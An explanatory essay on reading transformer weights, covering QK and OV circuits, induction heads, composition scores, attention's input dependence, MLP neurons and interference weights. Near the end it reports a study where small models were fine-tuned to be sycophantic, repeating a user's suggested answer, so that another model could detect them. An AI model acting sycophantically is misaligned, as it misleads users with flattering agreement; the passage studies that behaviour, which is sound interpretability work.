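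Suppose an early component writes its activation $a$ into a two-dimensional stream as $(2a, a)$. A later component that reads the stream with weights (1, 1) receives $3a$, and one that reads it with weights (1, −2) receives 0, so the virtual weights are 3 and 0. Rotating the stream would leave both unchanged, so virtual weights are meaningful even though the stream's coordinates aren't. They resemble the expanded weights of InceptionV1, except that multiplying weights there ignores the ReLUs between layers, and the stream has none.

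In a one-layer model, the stream at position $i$ after the attention layer is the present token's embedding plus what each head brings from position $i$ and earlier ones. Multiplying this sum by $W_U$ gives

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} a^h_{i,j}\, \left(W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\right) t_j ,$$

where $a^h_{i,j}$ is the share of attention that head $h$ gives to position $j$, and $W_{OV}^h = W_O^h W_V^h$. Elhage and colleagues call this step path expansion. It turns a product with one factor per layer into a sum with one term per route from token to logit. The direct route skips the heads and contributes the same kind of table as the model with no layers. Every other route passes through one head.

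### Two tables for each head

The attention shares come from two more matrices. A head multiplies the stream at the present position by $W_Q$ to get a query, and the stream at each position it can attend to by $W_K$ to get a key. The dot product of query and key is the attention score. In the first layer, leaving aside information about position, the score is

$$s^h_{i,j} = t_i^{T} \left(W_E^{T} W_{QK}^h W_E\right) t_j , \qquad W_{QK}^h = (W_Q^h)^{T} W_K^h .$$

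Each head thus has two tables over the vocabulary. The QK circuit, $W_E^{T} W_{QK} W_E$, shows how strongly the current token attends to another token. The OV circuit, $W_U W_{OV} W_E$, shows how attending to a token changes the logit of every possible next token. With the attention shares held fixed at their values from one run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens.

Reading the two tables together gives patterns of three tokens, which Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams. In "Israel … K → nes", for example, the head attends from "K" back to "Israel" and raises the logit of "nes", because "K" may be the start of "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament. Other skip-trigrams reflect how a tokenizer splits words. "Ralph" is usually a single token when a space precedes it, but splits into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph. Some heads attend from a lone "R" back to an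 earlier "Ralph" and predict "alph".

The tables also reveal mistakes. A head that has learned "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must attend to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and attending to "keep" must raise the logits of both "mind" and "bay". Because the OV table doesn't depend on the present token, the head also raises "bay" after "in" and "mind" after "at". In the invented example below, full attention to "keep" adds 4 to the logit of "mind" and 3 to that of "bay".

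| Present token | Share of attention on "keep" | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| in | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| at | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |

An attention head that promotes "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" also promotes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". When the head attends to "keep", it adds to the logits of both "mind" and "bay". The current token, "in" or "at", can scale both additions but can't change the ratio between them. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* points out that a model can avoid the problem by giving the two phrases to different heads with different OV circuits.

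Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this kind in their models' heads, though they did not measure how much the errors reduced accuracy. Reading the weights lets someone find "keep in bay" in the tables without waiting for a text that triggers it. Recognizing it as an error still requires knowing English, because a reader can't distinguish it from "keep in mind" by the numbers alone.

### Summarizing billions of entries

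With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each expanded OV matrix has around 2.5 billion entries. A layer of 12 heads has 24 matrices of this size, two per head, with about 60 billion entries in total. The entries are far from independent, since each matrix is a product that passes through only 64 dimensions, but there are still too many for anyone to read. The examples above came from searching for the largest entries.

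Individual entries can also be misleading. QK entries for different present tokens can't be compared directly, because softmax normalizes scores only within one present token's row. An entry near zero may mean only that another head already produces the same effect. Elhage and colleagues compared understanding the one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression or a large database. No algorithm remains mysterious, but there is too much detail for anyone to keep in mind.

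They wanted a summary that would at least identify copying, which seemed to take up much of the heads' capacity. A head copies if attending to a token raises the logit of that same token. They looked for this with eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. In an OV circuit, a positive eigenvalue corresponds to a weighted combination of tokens that raises its own logits. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, summarizes the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ of a matrix as

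$$\frac{\sum_k \lambda_k}{\sum_k |\lambda_k|} .$$

The value is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive. It is close to 0 for a typical random matrix, whose positive and negative eigenvalues roughly balance. Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer model were copying to a significant degree by the eigenvalue test. They got a consistent result when they inspected the largest weights.

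The test can fail because eigenvectors need not be at right angles to one another. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and the OV matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3 \\ -2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix [[4, 3], [−2, −1]] has eigenvalues 1 and 2, so it gets a perfect copying score of 1. But its second column shows that attending to the second token lowers that token's own logit by 1 and raises the other token's by 3. The matrix copies only on average, meaning that the mean of its diagonal entries, 4 and −1, is positive. This is always true when the eigenvalues have a positive sum, because the diagonal entries have the same sum.

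Elhage and colleagues knew of this weakness and tried other measures, such as the diagonal itself and how often a token raises its own logit more than any other logit. These gave similar results, but none was a fully satisfactory definition of copying. They considered positive eigenvalues strong evidence of copying, but not proof.

Adhikari's models had a vocabulary of only eight tokens, small enough to examine every eigenvalue. Each input contained two names followed by a repeat of one of them, and the task was to predict the other name. In a one-layer model with two heads, one head's OV circuit copied, and its output raised the scores of both names. The other head's OV circuit had a mixture of positive eigenvalues and complex ones with negative real parts, and its output mainly favoured the correct name over the repeated one. The two heads' outputs roughly cancelled for the repeated name.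 The eigenvalues fit the roles that Adhikari found by breaking down the model's output, including for the head that did not simply copy.

### How heads in different layers combine

A second attention layer would only add more skip-trigrams if its heads ignored the first layer. But a second-layer head reads a stream that already contains the first layer's outputs. Let $e_i$ be the embedding at position $i$ and $o_i$ the output of one first-layer head there. The attention score of a second-layer head then has four parts:

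$$(e_i + o_i)^{T} W_{QK} (e_j + o_j) = e_i^{T} W_{QK} e_j + o_i^{T} W_{QK} e_j + e_i^{T} W_{QK} o_j + o_i^{T} W_{QK} o_j .$$

The first term compares tokens, as in a one-layer model. In the second, the earlier head has changed the query, which is called Q-composition. In the third, it has changed the key, which is called K-composition. The fourth combines Q- and K-composition.

V-composition affects what a head moves rather than where it attends. If one head moves information from position 3 to position 5 and a later head moves it on to position 9, the pair acts like a single head that attends from 9 to 3. Elhage and colleagues call the pair a virtual attention head. Its OV matrix is $W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1}$, and its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns.

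To find out which heads combine, they calculated a composition score for each pair. For K-composition between an earlier head $h_1$ and a later head $h_2$, the score is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} \rVert_F \, \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F} .$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is zero if nothing the earlier head writes affects the later head's keys. The Q-composition score replaces $W_{QK}^{h_2}$ with its transpose, and the V-composition score replaces it with $W_{OV}^{h_2}$. Random matrices also score above zero, so Elhage and colleagues subtracted the score expected from random matrices of the same shape.

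The original diagram in "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" made its two-layer model appear simple. Only K-composition stood out, and it linked several second-layer heads to a single first-layer head that attended mainly to the previous token. A later correction explained that a software bug had affected the diagram. To save time, the software reordered the matrices in the product. This is valid when computing eigenvalues but can change the Frobenius norm, since two matrices may multiply to zero in one order and not in the other.

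The faulty score happened to respond strongly to the one pattern that the group went on to explain, and it filtered out other kinds of composition. In the corrected diagram, K-composition with the previous-token head, the central finding, is as important as before. But the model is more complex than it first appeared, because two of the second-layer heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

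*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) used the same K-composition score to follow a circuit as it formed during the training of a two-layer attention-only model. Two first-layer heads became previous-token heads, and two second-layer heads came to depend on them. Later in training, the scores between these second-layer heads and other first-layer heads fell.

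### The induction head

These second-layer heads are induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token and predicts that the same token will come next. If there is no earlier copy, it attends to a special token at the start of the text and has almost no effect.

Suppose the text so far is "red kite over red". An induction head should predict "kite".

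| Position | Token | Previous token, added by the first-layer head | Match with the query "red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | none | no |
| 2 | kite | red | yes |
| 3 | over | kite | no |
| 4 | red | over | no |

The previous-token head is in the first layer. At position 2, it attends to position 1 and adds a record of "red" to the stream, so position 2 now holds both "kite" and the fact that "red" came before it. At each later position, the head likewise records the preceding token.

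In the second layer, the induction head forms a query from the present token, "red" at position 4. It compares this query with keys made from each position's record of the preceding token, not from the token at that position. The record at position 2 is "red", so the head attends there. Its OV circuit then copies the token at position 2, which raises the logit of "kite".

The hard part is finding position 2, which the model does by changing the keys (K-composition). This method needs more than one layer, because the stream at position 2 initially contains "kite" and perhaps its position, but nothing about "red". *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proved more generally that, to solve the task, a one-layer transformer must be exponentially larger than a two-layer transformer needs to be.

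The explanation predicts that the induction head's OV circuit should copy, and that the K-composition table, $W_E^{T} W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} W_E$, should give high scores when the current token is the same as the token before the attended position. The OV and K-composition tables should therefore both have mostly positive eigenvalues. When Elhage and colleagues plotted every head by how positive the eigenvalues of each table were, all the induction heads were in the extreme corner where both values are high.

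They considered whether this was circular, since they had picked these heads for their strong K-composition. But a matrix with negative eigenvalues could equally have produced a large composition score, and the selection didn't require the OV circuits to copy. The objection therefore has little force, though the eigenvalue test still has its usual weakness.

Elhage and colleagues also ran the model on a sequence of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary and repeated three times. Such text has no familiar phrases, so a head that relied on learned statistics about which words go together would not help. The induction heads still attended to the token after the earlier copy of the current token. This is good evidence that the heads do what the researchers thought, even on inputs very unlike the training text.

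The random sequence doesn't show how they do it, because another circuit could pass the same test. Nanda's glossary describes one in which a first-layer head attends from the second "red" to the first and copies its position. A later head then adds one to that position and attends there, which is Q-composition. Elhage and colleagues' models couldn't use the simple form of this method, because they added position information only to queries and keys, not to the residual stream. When a model could use either circuit, researchers need to look inside it to tell which one it uses.

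*Induction in Both Directions* (2026) found Q- and K-composition together in masked diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. A hidden token can't serve as a query, so the induction heads compare neighbouring tokens instead. Some first-layer heads record the previous token, both at the hidden position and at the position to copy from, and others record the next token. In all six models, the term in which the same first-layer pathway supplied both query and key added 2.7 to 8.3 to the attention score, while every other term added less than 2.4.

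The account of the two-layer model covers only the simplest form of induction. Olah later wrote that the group thought this induction head used a single composition term, but had always expected others to match longer patterns. Later researchers have relied more on running models. The follow-up paper, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), scored heads by their activations, including how strongly they attend to the token after an earlier copy of the current token. *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching* (2023) used interventions to test and refine hypotheses about induction heads in an attention-only transformer.

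### Checking the equations by running the model

Even in the original work, Elhage and colleagues examined attention patterns as well as weights. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, an induction head helped to complete names such as "Dursley" that the tokenizer had split up. These patterns suggested the heads' function before the group explained the mechanism.

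Leaving out the virtual attention heads also needed support from data. No single pair had shown much V-composition, but two layers of 12 heads allow 144 pairs, and many small contributions could add up. Ordinary ablation can't remove these contributions separately, because they exist only as terms in the expanded equation and the model never computes them as separate activations.

The group's solution, which they called term-importance analysis, was to run the model several times on the same text:

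1. Run the model normally and save all the attention patterns.
2. Run it again with those patterns fixed. Save each head's output, but add zeros to the stream in its place. The resulting loss, which measures prediction error, reflects only the direct path.
3. Run it with the same patterns, and have each head add the output saved in step 2. Those outputs came from embeddings alone, so the loss now reflects the direct path and single heads. Save the new outputs that the heads compute.
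4. Repeat, adding the outputs saved in step 3. These include chains of two heads, which completes a two-layer model.

The difference in loss between steps 3 and 4, which measures the combined contribution of the virtual attention heads, was small. Most of the improvement over the direct path came from single heads, and those in the second layer mattered more than those in the first.

This analysis measures only V-composition. It keeps the attention patterns fixed, so the second-layer heads continue to attend where Q- and K-composition directed them, even in runs that remove the first layer's outputs. The result therefore doesn't reduce the importance of the first layer's previous-token head. The analysis also depends on the text used, so virtual attention heads may still matter on other inputs.

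### What made the reading possible

Path expansion works because attention is linear once the attention patterns are fixed, but MLP layers are nonlinear, so analysts can't multiply through them in the same way. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and many attention heads also read from them or write to them. Elhage and colleagues therefore expected their method to explain less than a third of a large model.

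Some attention circuits are still recognizable when MLP layers are present. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of three small character-level models, each with four layers that included MLPs, but withheld the embedding and unembedding matrices. Claude could do calculations on the weights but couldn't run the models on text. In all 15 attempts, its list of copying heads included the one that Kundu had measured. When asked which language each model had learned, Claude answered English every time, although one had been trained on Python code and another on romanized Japanese.

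Elhage and colleagues left layer normalization out of their equations, but their models still used it. The divisor in layer normalization changes the strength of every path that passes through it, so they couldn't easily compare the importance of paths that pass through different layers.

Depth also makes the weights harder to read, because each added layer multiplies the number of paths from token to logit. At each layer, a path either continues down the residual stream or passes through one of the heads. With 12 heads per layer, a one-layer model has 13 paths and a two-layer model has 169. A 12-layer model would have about 23 trillion, even before counting the ways in which heads can alter one another's attention. For any of these paths, the weights give the effect of attending to a token, but how much attention the token receives depends on the other tokens in the context.

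## Why attention that depends on the input limits what weights can show

A convolutional network applies the same connections to every image. If the connection from an early curve detector at the centre of a later neuron's window has a weight of 2, the detector adds 2 to that neuron's sum whenever it fires there at strength 1, regardless of the rest of the image. An attention head's OV matrix is also fixed, but the model multiplies its effect by a share of attention that it recalculates for every text.

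Elhage and colleagues showed that any convolution can be rewritten as a set of attention heads, one for each offset in the window, each always attending at its own offset. A previous-token head attends at a nearly constant offset, and researchers can read its weights much as they read a grid in InceptionV1. But most heads have no constant offset. A head that attends to the previous verb might reach back two tokens in one sentence and fifteen in the next.

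### The same weights in three contexts

Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of these exponentials over all positions. Suppose a head gives one token a score of 4 and nine others a score of 0. The exponentials are 54.6 for the token that scores 4 and 1 for each of the others, so that token gets 54.6/63.6, or about 86% of the attention. If one of the other nine scores 6 instead, its exponential is 403, and the share of the token that scores 4 falls to 54.6/466, or about 12%.

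Suppose also that full attention to the first token would add 5 to the logit of some next word.

| Other tokens in the context | Share for the token that scores 4 | Added to the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Nine that score 0 | 86% | 4.3 |
| Eight that score 0, one that scores 6 | 12% | 0.6 |
| 999 that score 0 | 5% | 0.3 |

The QK entry of 4 and the OV entry of 5 are the same in every row. Anyone who has the weights and the text can still calculate the result exactly, at least in a one-layer model. But no single number describes how strongly the first token influences the next word, as the number 2 did for the curve detector.

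### What else comes between a weight and its effect

Adding the same amount to every score in a row leaves the attention shares unchanged. A score of 104 against nine scores of 100 gets the same 86% share as a score of 4 against nine scores of 0. A search for the largest QK entries may therefore only turn up rows in which every entry is large, and Elhage and colleagues found no clearly correct way to normalize the entries. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* that the constant GPT-2 adds to its keys shifts every score in a row equally, so these trained parameters have no effect on the model.

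In the second layer, a table of token pairs is no longer enough to describe attention scores, because the score for a pair can also depend on a third token and on where an earlier head attended. In "red kite over red", an induction head at the last "red" gives "kite" a high score because an earlier head has recorded that "red" came before it. In "blue kite over red", the induction head compares the same two tokens, but the score is low because "blue" came before "kite". Elhage and colleagues needed a six-dimensional array to write such scores out in full.

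Virtual attention heads are even more sensitive to context, because each one's pattern is the product of its members' patterns. If two attention shares both fall from 86% to 12%, their product falls from 74% to 1.4%. Virtual heads contributed little in the two-layer model, but they become far more numerous as a model gets deeper, and Elhage and colleagues suspected that they matter more in larger models.

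Analysts often treat the input-dependent divisor in layer normalization as a nuisance, but Kamoda and colleagues found that it does real work in GPT-2. The model adds a learned vector $p$ for the position to each token's embedding $e$. In the first layer, the score from position $i$ to position $j$ is then

$$s_{i,j} = \frac{(e_i+p_i)\,W_{QK}\,(e_j+p_j)^{T}}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j} + \frac{b\,(e_j+p_j)^{T}}{\sigma_j},$$

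where $\sigma$ is the divisor from layer normalization and $b$ comes from the constant that the model adds to its queries.

GPT-2's position vector for the first token has an unusually high variance, so the normalization divisor $\sigma$ is large there. Suppose every position would score −30 without normalization, and $\sigma$ is 10 for the first position and 1 for the others. The first position then scores −3 and gets almost all the attention. Kamoda and colleagues compare this to an if-then condition on position. They could find it in the weights because $\sigma$ in the first layer depends only on a token and its position. In later layers, $\sigma$ also depends on the outputs of earlier layers.

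Many newer models use rotary position embedding, which rotates queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions. As *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* (2025) sets out, the score between a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$ is

$$q_m^{T} M_{n-m}\, k_n ,$$

where the rotation $M_{n-m}$ depends on the distance between them. For one pair of coordinates with identical query and key vectors of length 1, the score is the cosine of the angle. It is 1 at no rotation, 0 at 90 degrees and −1 at 180 degrees, so the same two tokens can attract or repel each other depending on how far apart they are. The OV matrix is unaffected, as *RoVE* (2026) notes. An analyst could still calculate a separate QK table for each distance, but a context of several thousand tokens would need several thousand tables per head.

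### Freezing the attention pattern

Analysts can avoid many of these difficulties by freezing an attention-only model's attention patterns at their values from one run, as Elhage and colleagues did. The logits are then linear in the tokens, apart from layer normalization, so an analyst can list how much each token raised or lowered a given logit and along which path.

This list is exact for the recorded text, but it can be wrong if even one word changes. For example, if we replace a token that scores 0 in the first row of the table with one that scores 6, the model gives the new token 87% of the attention, and the first token's contribution drops to 0.6. With the old attention pattern frozen, the new token would get only the 1.6% share of the token it replaced, and the first token would still contribute 4.3.

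Freezing attention also leaves out why the head attended where it did. For "red kite over red", the frozen account would show a head copying "kite" from position 2. It would omit the previous-token head's role in directing attention to that position, because the recorded pattern already includes that effect. Attribution methods that freeze attention have the same limitation.

The recorded attention pattern isn't enough to show which tokens matter, either. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews two experiments from 2019 that made researchers doubt relying on it for this. Jain and Wallace substituted attention patterns very different from the learned ones and could get identical predictions. Serrano and Smith found that removing tokens with high attention often changed little, while removing tokens with low attention sometimes did great damage.

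Elhage and colleagues point out that a head can give a token a large share of its attention and still move almost no information from it. When no token matches, a head often attends to a default token whose value vector is very short. The team therefore plotted attention multiplied by the length of the value vector. This better indicates how much information a head moves, but researchers still have to intervene to find out whether the model's output depends on that information.

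### Identifying induction heads by their behaviour

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, the 2022 sequel to the work on two-layer models, Olsson and colleagues moved from small models to ones with up to 13 billion parameters. They wrote that weights and eigenvalues were much more complicated to analyse in large models with MLP layers, so they defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens, the test already used on the two-layer model. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the right token and raises that token's logit, however its weights produce this behaviour.

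"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" examined whether induction heads account for most in-context learning, defined as a model predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. The paper measured this as the difference in loss between the 50th token and the 500th.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports results from 34 models tracked through training and more than 50,000 ablations of individual heads. In models with at least two layers, in-context learning rose from under 0.15 nats (the unit of loss) to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the same short window in which induction heads formed. One-layer models, which can't form these heads in the usual way, never improved much.

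A shared cause could explain the timing. Models might learn at that point to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful circuits together. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture to let each head mix the key of every token with the key of the token before it:

$$k_j' = \lambda\,k_j + (1-\lambda)\,k_{j-1} ,$$

where training sets $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. This supplies the information about the previous token that an induction head otherwise gets from an earlier layer. One-layer models with the change did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it sooner. The result supports a causal role for induction, though in a large model other mechanisms could still do much of the work.

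Ablation gave the clearest results. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. Removing the heads also reduced in-context learning in small models with MLPs, but the size of that effect is harder to interpret because attention and MLP layers might produce in-context learning jointly. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models.

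| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The large models also contained heads that fit the definition but did more than copy. One head in a 40-layer model passed the test on random tokens and also attended to the matching words when a sentence appeared in English, French and German. It scored 0.85 for attending to the right place but 0.20 for copying, compared with 0.75 and 0.89 for a head that copied literally. Olsson and colleagues could find heads of this kind with their behavioural test but could not reverse-engineer them, and a test on random tokens shows only part of what such a head does.

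Later work filled in some of the missing ablations. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) set the output of every induction head to zero while models learned to predict synthetic sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. A model with 3 billion was badly impaired but still did better than chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect in any model. This is good causal evidence for ordinary language models with MLPs, although the task was artificial and the models were still fairly small.

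### Inferring what heads do from parameters alone

Because attention depends on the input, it is hard to tell from the weights when a head will act and how strongly. It is easier to tell what the head does to a token it attends to, because the OV matrix is the same for every input. Elhelo and Geva (2024) used this fact in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* to study heads in six models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1.

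Without running the model, they calculated each head's expanded OV table and checked it against lists of word pairs for 20 relations, such as country to capital or verb to past tense. For the pair France and Paris, they checked whether "Paris" was among the 10 highest entries in the row for "France" (25 for Llama, which has a larger vocabulary). If at least 15% of a relation's pairs passed, they counted the head as implementing that relation.

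The method treats a head deep in the network as if it received raw token embeddings, but its actual input is a residual stream that earlier layers have changed. To test how much this matters, Elhelo and Geva ran the models on prompts such as "This is a document about England" and checked which tokens each head promoted. When they forced each head in the 8-billion-parameter Llama to attend only to the word in question, the scores from weights and the scores from running the model had a correlation between 0.71 and 0.95 for most relations. With normal attention, many correlations stayed about as high. For mapping a word to its last letter, however, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.36, which suggests that some heads do different things in different contexts. For products and their companies, the correlation was only 0.46 even when attention was restricted to the word.

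They then removed the heads that scored highest for a relation, up to 150 in most models, and compared the damage with that from removing as many random heads. These are some of the accuracies for Pythia 12B:

| Task | Intact model | Without the relation's heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Year to following year | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| Word to first letter | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.87 |
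| Copying | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

Performance on unrelated tasks usually fell much less, though removing the heads for comparative adjectives cut accuracy on control tasks from 0.92 to 0.63. The drops in Llama-3.1 were often smaller, but for 9 of 11 relations they were larger than both the drops from removing random heads and the drops on control tasks. The heads identified from the parameters clearly mattered, in models far too large to read in full.

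OV tables also revealed heads that studies of particular prompts had missed. In two smaller GPT-2 models, Elhelo and Geva recovered all the heads that earlier work had identified as copying names or retrieving capitals, and found others with similar functions, 25 in one model and 46 in the other. These extra heads may work in other circuits or may rarely attend to the relevant words, but the OV table doesn't show which.

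For heads with no relation chosen in advance, GPT-4o received the tokens that each head transformed most strongly and the outputs the head promoted for them. It described a pattern for 62% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. The figure was 60% to 96% in the middle and upper layers, but only 20% to 60% in the early and last layers. Early heads may work with features that don't correspond to output words. The method would also miss functions that depend on position, or on phrases that no pair of tokens can express.

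*Beyond Components* (2025) uses both the weights and runs of the model. It splits each QK and OV matrix into pairs of input and output directions, then learns which pairs a task needs. For a task already studied in GPT-2, the selected directions were concentrated in heads that earlier researchers had found with other methods.

Where a head attends is harder to infer, but Kamoda and colleagues made progress in GPT-2's first layer by separating the effects of tokens from those of positions. They found that head 7 gives high scores to pairs of fragments that can form a word. From "iens", its highest scores go to "sap" and "Al", which would complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". The position terms are higher for nearby tokens. Together, the two effects could help the model reassemble words that the tokenizer has split.

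On real text, head 7 attended mostly to nearby tokens, as its position terms predicted. For head 1, the position terms predicted attention mainly to the current token, but the measured pattern differed. Kamoda and colleagues attribute this to the token terms, which range much more widely in that head and can outweigh position. Each term could be read from the weights, but which one prevailed depended on the text. Their decomposition relies on GPT-2's learned position vectors and covers only the first layer, before any heads have combined.

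Kundu recently tested whether a language model could find both what a head does and where it attends. He fine-tuned three pairs of small Gemma models, each model with 72 heads, training one in each pair to answer correctly and the other to repeat the user's suggested answer. Claude Opus 5.5 had to identify the sycophantic model and locate the difference in the network. Using only the weights, it chose correctly in all six attempts, two per pair, mainly by finding late heads whose OV circuits copied answer labels such as "A" or "3" more strongly. GPT-6 Astra had failed all four attempts in the study Kundu was replicating, though it may not have had the same access to the embeddings.

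Claude was less successful at locating the difference. Kundu had set a test in advance that required a head to attend to the suggestion much more in the sycophantic model than in the honest one. The heads Claude named from weights alone all failed, with only about 8% of their attention on the suggestion. When Claude could also see attention patterns on prompts it wrote itself, it named heads in earlier layers, and these passed in all six attempts. The later heads may still help to copy the answer once another head has found it, but Kundu did not ablate them to check.

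## MLP layers, superposition and connections that mean nothing

Most of a standard transformer's weights are in its MLP layers. If the residual stream has $d$ dimensions, the four matrices of an attention layer have about $4d^2$ entries in total, and the two matrices of an MLP layer have about $8d^2$.

Researchers have had much less success reading MLP weights. Each neuron's nonlinear function makes the effect of one input depend on the others, and many neurons are polysemantic. Features with clearer meanings are easier to label than neurons, but many of the connections between them exist only because the features overlap.

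### Reading up to a neuron, but not through it

Elhage and colleagues described how to read an MLP neuron in a one-layer model. Path expansion still works up to the nonlinear function, so the product $W_{in} W_E$, where $W_{in}$ is the layer's input matrix, gives how strongly each current token excites or inhibits each neuron. $W_{in} W_{OV}^h W_E$ gives the same for tokens that head $h$ attends to, and $W_U W_{out}$ gives how each neuron's activation changes every logit.

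A reader has one table for the neuron's inputs and another for its outputs, but can't simply multiply them. For example, a neuron with two inputs, $x$ and $y$, might compute ReLU(x + y).

| y | Output when x = 0 | Output when x = 1 | Effect of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weight from $x$ is 1 in every row, but $x$ has no effect when $y$ is −2. Many language models use smoother functions than the ReLU, so the effect fades instead of stopping abruptly. In the gated MLPs of many newer models, a neuron multiplies two values computed separately from the residual stream, so each scales the effect of the other.

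The OpenAI group could read InceptionV1's curve detectors despite their ReLUs because it had labelled the neurons in each layer and could work through the network one layer at a time. Elhage and colleagues thought MLP layers would need the same approach. Just as an analyst can freeze the attention pattern from one run, they can record which MLP neurons were on and treat the layer as linear. But ten ReLU neurons can be on or off in 1,024 combinations, each giving a different linear function.

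### How bad the neurons are as units

Elhage and colleagues struggled to form hypotheses about what MLP neurons did, though they had reasons to expect neurons with clear meanings. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which should encourage features to line up with neurons, and an MLP layer has more dimensions than the residual stream. They had more success about 5% of the way through the model, where neurons often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

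Many researchers have since replaced neurons with the features of a transcoder, a wider substitute layer trained to predict an MLP layer's output from its input while using few features at a time. Recent results suggest that neurons are better units than this shift implied. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tested how easy it is to distinguish the texts that activate a unit from other texts. In Gemma 3 4B, neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the test used only the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when it used the full range. Many transcoder features were near copies of single neurons, and these copies accounted for around half of feature activations in late layers. However, transcoders were much better at representing specific two-word phrases. The best-matching transcoder feature fired on the phrase itself in 75.6% of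 cases, while the best-matching neuron almost never did.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 200 MLP neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of Llama 3.1 8B's preference for verbs that agree with their subjects. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse because they used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output instead of the neurons' activations, which made the circuits about 100 times larger.

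The researchers found these 200 neurons by attribution on example sentences, though, so the result doesn't show that reading weights alone works. They froze each nonlinear function at its state on the sentence in question, which avoids the problem in the table above, but only for the sentences they tried.

### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose researchers had a perfect set of features, each with a single meaning. They would still find connections that mean nothing. For example, imagine a model that has to store three features (French text, chess and tax law) in two dimensions and then recover them. It can place them 120 degrees apart:

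$$f_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad f_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad f_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

To recover a feature, the model takes the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction. Each direction's dot product with itself is 1. For French and chess, the dot product is $1 \times (-\tfrac12) + 0 \times \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} = -0.5$, and the other pairs give the same result.

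| From | To French | To chess | To tax law |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Chess | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Tax law | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The −0.5 between chess and French is the cosine of 120 degrees and would be the same whatever the features stood for, so a reader of this table would be wrong to conclude that chess suppresses French. If chess alone is active at strength 1, French receives −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zero. A French article about chess activates both features, so each comes out at 0.5 instead of 1. The connection is part of the model's computation and can do damage, but it reflects no relationship between chess and French.

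Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such connections interference weights. Olah had set out the underlying idea, weight superposition, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*. Suppose two layers both store their features in superposition. Let $u_i$ be the direction of feature $i$ in the earlier layer, $v_j$ the direction of feature $j$ in the later one, and $W^*_{ij}$ the weight that would ideally connect them. The matrix between the layers is then roughly

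$$W \approx \sum_{i,j} W^*_{ij}\, v_j u_i^{T} .$$

The measured connection from feature $k$ to feature $l$ is $v_l^{T} W u_k$. Each ideal weight $W^*_{ij}$ adds $W^*_{ij}\,(u_i \cdot u_k)(v_j \cdot v_l)$ to this number, even if it connects two other features.

If two layers each hold three features at 120 degrees to one another, and the network needs only one connection between them, of strength 1, someone reading the weights will find nine connections. The intended one has weight 1, the four that share its source or its target have weight −0.5, and the other four have weight −0.5 × −0.5 = 0.25.

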